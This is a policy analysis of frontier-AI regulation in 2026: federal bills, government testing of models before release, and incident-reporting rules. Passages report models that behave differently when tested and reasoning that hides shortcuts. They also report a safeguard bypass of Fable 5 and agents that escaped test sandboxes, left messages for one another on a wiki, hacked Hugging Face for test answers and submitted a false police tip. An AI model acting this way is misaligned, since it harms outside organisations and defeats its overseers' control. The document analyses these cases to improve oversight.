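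Competition with China is a stronger argument against rules that delay releases than against disclosure laws. Neither state requires a waiting period or approval before release, so a company loses time only if its own framework requires it to stop. Rivals might still learn something useful from what companies publish, so the exemption for trade secrets matters.

Defenders of the state laws answer that Congress has passed no substitute. If a court or a new statute removed SB 53, the public would again depend on what companies chose to publish. Defenders also say, correctly, that the laws impose only light duties, but this is their main weakness as a means of oversight. California can require a company to disclose how it judges whether a model is dangerous and to follow that method, but it cannot test the model itself or require a better method.

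### A trade offered in the House

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. It would set federal rules for frontier developers and preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But it would leave in place New York's rules on AI in advertising and California's on chatbots and deepfake pornography, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

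The full draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026) from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, also covers research computing, public data and liquid cooling. Its definition of acceptable risk mitigation refers to the anticipated benefits of frontier AI, while SB 53 has no such balancing test. Such a test could let a very useful model carry more risk than a less useful one, and someone would have to estimate both the benefits and the risks. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

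Under a three-year limit on preemption, developers get a period with one set of rules, and states recover their powers afterward if Congress does nothing more. But if the preemption began at once and the federal duties had to wait a year for regulations, developers would have fewer binding duties during that year than they have now.

In July the pair turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill would also create a public federal register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners to the Commerce Department. The register would let outsiders see which companies are covered, which they cannot tell in California.

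### The Senate in September 2026

The Senate took up the subject later and considered stronger powers. Cruz was working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

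A duty of care would go well beyond SB 53. A company with a lax framework can comply with the California law by following that framework, but under a duty of care, an official or a court could find the framework itself unreasonable. By 29 September, however, the Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

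That same day Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, and a single objection is enough to block passage under that procedure, as Belmore (2026) noted in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The bill was so new that it had no number. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans, report incidents and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.

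Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to address state laws too. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies nearing the largest initial public offerings in history would regulate themselves if it hurt their share price. The objection prevented a vote that would have shown how many senators supported the bill.

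Warner's bill was one of several federal proposals for frontier AI. The table gives the last step reported for each.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R) | Compulsory Energy Department testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Sent to committee, September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Federal frontier rules and three years of preemption | Draft published, June 2026 |
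| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, transparency reports and a public register | Introduced, July 2026 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner (D) | Model weights to the National Security Agency 21 days before release | Introduced, 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | An emergency "kill switch" for AI | Blocked in the Senate, September 2026 |
| Unnamed duty-of-care bill | Cruz (R), Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Reasonable steps against harm, power to block models, preemption | Talks stalled, September 2026 |
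| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Safety board with access 45 days before release | Blocked in the Senate, 29 September 2026 |

LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes Josh Hawley's bill, and PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* describes Warner's earlier one. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that John Kennedy's bill also failed after a request for unanimous consent. Republicans lead five of the seven proposals, and Hawley repeated his call for mandatory testing on the day Cruz blocked Warner, so support for compulsory federal duties does not follow party lines neatly. The harder disagreements are about which body should judge a model and whether the states must give up their own rules in return.

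### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The morning after the election, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that they might finish with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, and that strong AI legislation now looked much more likely. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), Democrats plan many AI bills for January 2027, a sharp change from a Republican Congress that mostly promoted AI development. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Its senior Democrat published a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

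The new majorities are still too small to pass a contested bill on their own. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the veto threat creates an opening for light regulation that addresses the core concerns.

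In November, members of both parties formed a caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Any bill that attracts enough Republicans will probably include some preemption of state laws, since Cruz and the White House have sought it for two years. Democrats would then have to decide how much federal testing and enforcement to demand in exchange for suspending California's and New York's laws.

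## Government testing of models before release

California and New York require developers to publish their own test results but do not authorize state officials to test models. The US government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model, but it does not appear to have run an evaluation yet. Chinese officials test a service before launch by asking it questions, mainly to check its content.

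### How a test works

Testers usually reach a model through an API, sending it questions and reading the answers much as a customer would. The Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that outside evaluators typically cannot examine a model's weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer. With an API alone, they can see that a model refused a request but cannot check its activations for signs that it recognised the request as a test.

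Safeguards make it harder to measure a model's hacking ability, because a model may refuse to write an attack that it is able to write. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks with its safeguards off and 1% with them on. The first figure indicates what a thief could do with stolen weights, since the thief could remove the safeguards, and the second indicates what an ordinary customer could do. Government testers need both figures, so the developer has to give them one version of the model with safeguards and one without.

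Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. They give the model tools such as a command line, run it in a scaffold (software that lets it act, see the result and act again) and limit how many tokens it can use. If they do this badly, they will underestimate what the model can do. Even skilled testers can get different scores from the same model. CAISI (2026) says that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a common programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token limits.

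A test score means little until testers decide what score would indicate danger. Completing 60% of the hacking tasks might be alarming if they resemble attacks on a hospital, but trivial if they resemble student exercises. Testers should set the threshold before they see the score, because afterwards both they and the developer will have reasons to move it.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

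CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements also cover assessments after release.

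CAISI can borrow specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Some of them have information about weapons or foreign hackers that companies are not allowed to have, so they can judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker.

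The agreements do not let CAISI block a model's release. NIST says they support "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do about a bad result.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's new order on frontier models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and to publish where possible, because outside researchers build on its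 findings. The pause was either brief or partial, since CAISI published new results in July.

### What the published tests found

CAISI's detailed public reports from 2025 and 2026 are mainly about Chinese open-weight models, which it can download and test without the developer's consent. The reports contain little information about unreleased American models, but they show how CAISI works.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, from hacking to mathematics. It committed itself to the set of tests before seeing the results and included two that it considered free of leaked questions. To combine the scores, it used a method from school examinations that estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

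Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports a model's ability on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times as high. On a task whose difficulty equals DeepSeek V4's ability, DeepSeek V4 would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures put DeepSeek V4 level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The measured gap between DeepSeek and American models depended heavily on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's published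 GPQA-Diamond score, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain CAISI's lower rating. Developers may choose benchmarks that favour their models, and public questions can leak into training data, so an overseer needs some tests that developers have never seen. CAISI had earlier judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, to be only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model.

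The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also tests frontier models, joined CAISI to examine Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one of them, ExploitBench, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary programs on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

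The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most capable models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

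The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but Kimi K3's stayed on and did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot had opened the model to users on 16 July, the results came out on 23 July, and the weights were due for release by 27 July. Testers can therefore produce useful results within a week, although Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, and its overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

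### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic's Mythos models were a major reason the White House came to support testing. In April 2026 the company limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability, and the NSA was reportedly among them, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, by Anthropic's count, and could also work out how to exploit them. Officials who saw such a model before its release could repair government systems before criminals had anything similar.

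President Trump's order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified cyber benchmark that defines "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. Under the order, developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early.

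The government gets access for up to 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days include about 21 working days, close to the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice, but a developer could offer less time.

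The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. They have to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent, but the order does not name CAISI. This arrangement makes sense for hacking, where the NSA has more expertise, but is a poor one for biology or loss of control, which the benchmark does not cover.

### The unpublished August framework

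The White House finished the framework at the start of August and showed it to selected companies at a meeting on August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The administration chose not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an official told reporters even unclassified rules need not go to everyone.

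Public information about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open-weight models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, models would be kept in high-security storage, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

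When a developer submits a model shortly before release, testers examine nearly the same model that customers will use, but the developer has little time to fix what they find and has probably already planned the launch. Testing an earlier version would leave more time for fixes, though later training might change the model's abilities. A sensible procedure would test both, starting with a rough check of the early version.

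*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

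On 9 September, 28 organisations signed a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asking Trump to publish the framework. The signatories included both the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see the framework before it wrote a law. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the White House had still not released the framework.

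The request seems reasonable. Publishing the exact hacking tasks would let developers train for them, and publishing the threshold might tell adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous. Neither reason for secrecy applies to the length of a review, the officials in charge or how a company can dispute a finding.

### The EU's power to demand access

The AI Office can test a general-purpose model without its provider's consent. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows an evaluation to check compliance when the provider's documents and answers are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting access.

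The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission's access can match everything the provider's own employees have, which is far more than an API offers. The Commission can also set a deadline and a minimum speed, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use.

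The Commission may order the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity. This protects later evaluations as well as the current one, because a provider that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

The office can appoint independent experts to do the testing, from a standing list or from its scientific panel. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may leave few candidates, because many of the people who know how to probe a frontier model have recently worked for an AI laboratory. Providers can object to an expert's independence.

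By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Office had used these powers to evaluate a model. Its known steps were requests for information and questions about incidents. This fits Article 92, which allows a compliance test only when such information is insufficient. The rules do not require a test before release, so a model can reach Europeans before any EU official has tried it. The US government, by contrast, has tested models but has no power to require further tests.

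### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If it fails on a fraction p of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, testers set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

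A test with no failures in 1,000 trials rules out failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When no failures occur, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials, all without failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in a million such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | About 29,500 |
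| 1,000 | 0.30% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 10 |

A failure rate of up to 0.3% might be acceptable when the failure is a rude answer, but not when it is usable instructions for a pathogen. Even 300,000 trials without a failure would not rule out a rate of ten failures per million requests.

Real tests are often weaker than the table implies because the trials are not independent. If the 1,000 trials consist of 100 questions asked ten times each, and the model always answers a given question the same way, the testers have in effect run only 100 trials, and the limit rises to almost 3%. Attackers also do not pick questions at random. They rephrase a request until one version works and then share it, so a failure that random sampling would almost never find can become common within a day.

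Demanding tests of ability also have small samples, because each attempt can take hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attacks on the simulated network, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The testers could safely say that the model was capable of the attack, but not how reliably it would succeed.

### How a dangerous model can pass

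These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real ones. If a model refuses only when it detects a test, its refusals in testing do not show how it will behave in use, however many trials are run. Testers can disguise their questions as ordinary work. They can also examine the model's internals for signs that it recognises a test, but outside evaluators seldom get the deeper access this requires.

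By August 2026, UK AISI had warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models in its tests, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026). *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October AISI published technical guidance on gaps that arise while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

Testers sometimes read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, looking for plans to cheat. That reasoning can be misleading. If a developer penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model might learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. A tester who relied on the reasoning would then think the model had improved more than it had. Government testers therefore need the developer to tell them how it trained the model's reasoning before they can decide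 how far to trust that reasoning.

Weak elicitation can also make a dangerous model look safe. Each attempt on the simulated network was limited to 100 million tokens, but a well-funded attacker could use more. Users may also find better prompts and scaffolds in the months after release than testers found in 30 days. A government should therefore treat a low score as a minimum estimate of ability and repeat the test as methods improve.

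Developers also keep changing their products. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 launched with much stronger safeguards for general use. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company changed those safeguards within three weeks. A test of the original Fable 5 would still have been a fair guide to the model's abilities, but not to its new safeguards.

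### The case for voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to how much developers provide willingly. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and computing power for the testers' research. A law could require access, but it is harder to require engineers to be helpful. Engineers may also speak more freely when no penalty is at stake, as in the EU's compliance dialogues.

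Voluntary agreements also have the advantage of being faster than legislation. CAISI and a developer can amend an agreement when a new danger appears, while Congress has yet to pass any law on frontier models. The agreements have also let experts who work with classified information start without a long argument in Congress over which agency should be in charge.

Those benefits depend on the developer wanting to take part. The laboratories with the best relations with Washington will get the most testing, and a reckless one can refuse it. Congress could make access compulsory and still keep much of the cooperation, since banks speak frankly with supervisors they have no right to turn away. The argument from speed is strongest for the content of the tests, which officials should be able to change quickly under any system.

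### When tester and developer disagree

Ten days after the June order disclaimed any mandatory licence, the government forced two models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew access for all users.

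The company argued that the bypass was minor. It said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

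Anthropic measured how much the bypass helped an attacker, which seems to have been very little. Officials may have worried more about outsiders getting past the safeguards within three days, and about what the next method would unlock. Both concerns are reasonable, and there was no agreed scale for weighing them. Anthropic and other companies have since proposed one, which would score a bypass on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it.

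Government testers may have disagreed with each other. Cyber Security News (2026) attributed the original concerns to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers, while Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. A published CAISI report would be better evidence of CAISI's findings than Anthropic's own account.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known use of export controls in this way. It also noted Anthropic's complaint that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Five Democratic senators demanded to know what standards officials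 were applying. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gao that companies cannot really refuse to cooperate once the White House decides a model threatens national security.

That makes American testing less voluntary than the order's text suggests. It also weakens the argument from trust, because a developer that shares a worrying result might lose its product without a hearing. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute. Such a process would have to define in advance how dangerous a model must be to be blocked, give the developer written reasons and a quick appeal, and establish which agency's test counts when two agencies disagree.

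## Reporting serious incidents

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems during their developers' tests. The EU, California and China had reporting rules in force by then, but they fit these events poorly.

### Who must report, and by when

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since added their own rules.

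The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", a vague phrase that sets no specific deadline. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that signed it. The table compares them with the American and Chinese deadlines.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
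| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
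| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| China | Larger cybersecurity incident at critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Sector regulator and police |
| China | Larger cybersecurity incident at most other network operators | 4 hours | Provincial cyberspace office |

Under the Code, the reporting period begins when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The company must report the incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Companies have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack may still be spreading.

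The EU has separate deadlines for high-risk systems, which Latham & Watkins gives as 15, 10 and 2 days. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incident reporting covers only those systems. The Commission published a reporting template for the largest models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

The EU also requires much more detail than California. A signatory's first report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks, then send a final version with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's statute, as published by CounselStack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and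 a note on whether the incident involved internal use. Developers may amend the report later but do not have to. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the four kinds: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained.

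Cybersecurity breaches are not on the Act's list, although the Code gives them a five-day reporting deadline. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading. A company could therefore argue that a break-in with no serious harm was not a "serious incident" and that the deadline never applied. The better reading is probably that signatories promised to report serious breaches, since the deadline would otherwise have little purpose. The Commission could settle the question with brief guidance.

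California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

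If a thief copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, a signatory to the EU Code would have to tell the AI Office within five days. In California, the first clause would not require the developer to report the theft. The state would normally learn of it through this channel only after someone had used the model to do grave harm. Only the fourth clause covers a warning sign, and it applies only when the model itself engages in deception.

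China requires the fastest reporting, but under general cybersecurity rules. Measures in force since November 2025 cover events that damage networks, information systems or the data in them, and the reporting duty begins at the second-lowest of four severity levels. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The theft of valuable weights could qualify, but a model helping someone design a pathogen would not, because that would not damage a network. The 2023 measures on generative AI separately require providers to report unlawful content they discover, a duty that concerns what a service outputs to the public.

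### The break-ins of 2026

The best-documented case began in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The main one was a research model for internal use only. Its agents, copies of the model working on separate tasks, found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents obtained limited private data and gained full control of one of the company's servers. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

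Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. It published a notice on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. People at first thought one or two agents were responsible. METR later investigated and counted about 700 over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

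Two earlier OpenAI incidents came to light in September. In May, agents had used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Independent security researchers said that agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, that month. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

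Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. According to the company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. UK government testers reported another case.

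Meta confirmed a similar event in August, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's followed in September, and the Indian Express described it in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Meta never signed the EU's Code, so the five-day deadline did not bind it. If its case was a serious incident, Meta only had to report it without undue delay.

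### Two incidents against the rules

The Hugging Face and wiki incidents both involved OpenAI agents, but outsiders can reconstruct the dates for only one of them.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agents find Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and run code on its servers the next day | May |
| Detection by OpenAI | Security alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Date not public |
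| Disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Outside report on 4 September; OpenAI confirms on 5 September |
| EU Code | Met as a serious cybersecurity breach; clock starts 20 July, report due 25 July | Doubtful; clock would start when OpenAI learned of it |
| California | Doubtful, since nobody was injured; clock would start 20 July, report due 4 August | Probably not met |
| New York | Law not in force; 72 hours from 20 July would have ended on 23 July | Law not in force |
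| China | Outside its jurisdiction; a similar case in China would count only if the damage was large | Outside its jurisdiction; no sign of damage on that scale |

The EU column assumes that the Act covers models under test, a point lawyers dispute. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face case reportable but warns that future cases may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the case probably falls outside the reporting duty.

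In California, the duty to report depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the agents certainly got round its controls. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests of deception would not obviously apply. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting could rely on the difference between getting round controls and deceiving the developer.

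The starting date is less certain than it appears in the table. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was, and testing resumed after repairs. The Hugging Face break-in came later, but if a reportable event had occurred in May, the Code does not specify whether the company would have "become aware" of it when the first engineer noticed or weeks later, when a manager understood.

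OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems or the wiki, and inferred that the company might be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly. But accounts conflict on whether it reported the wiki incident. Asked about that incident on 7 September, a Commission spokesman said officials had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He may have meant the Hugging Face report. He also refused to say when the report had arrived (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026), so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

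The wiki incident is hard to cover with any rule based on harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, pointed out that thousands of posts on an abandoned website fit neither the Code's category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. An overseer would still want to know that agents were organising themselves on someone else's website, and two months later other OpenAI agents used a message board to coordinate an attack. Under the Code, a near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident. Companies have to report patterns of near misses only when they seem connected to an actual serious incident. An overseer would learn much more from a short notice of each near miss, even if companies had a month to send it.

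### When the developer does not notice

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with others in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

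The tip probably met none of the definitions, because it caused no serious harm. But it exposes a weakness in all the American and EU deadlines, which start only when the developer notices the incident. Suppose a developer overlooks a reportable incident for 60 days and then files on the last permitted day. New York would receive its report about 63 days after the event and California after 75, and both reports would be on time. Lawyers have discussed the 12-day difference between the two laws at length, but it is a fifth of the time the developer took to notice.

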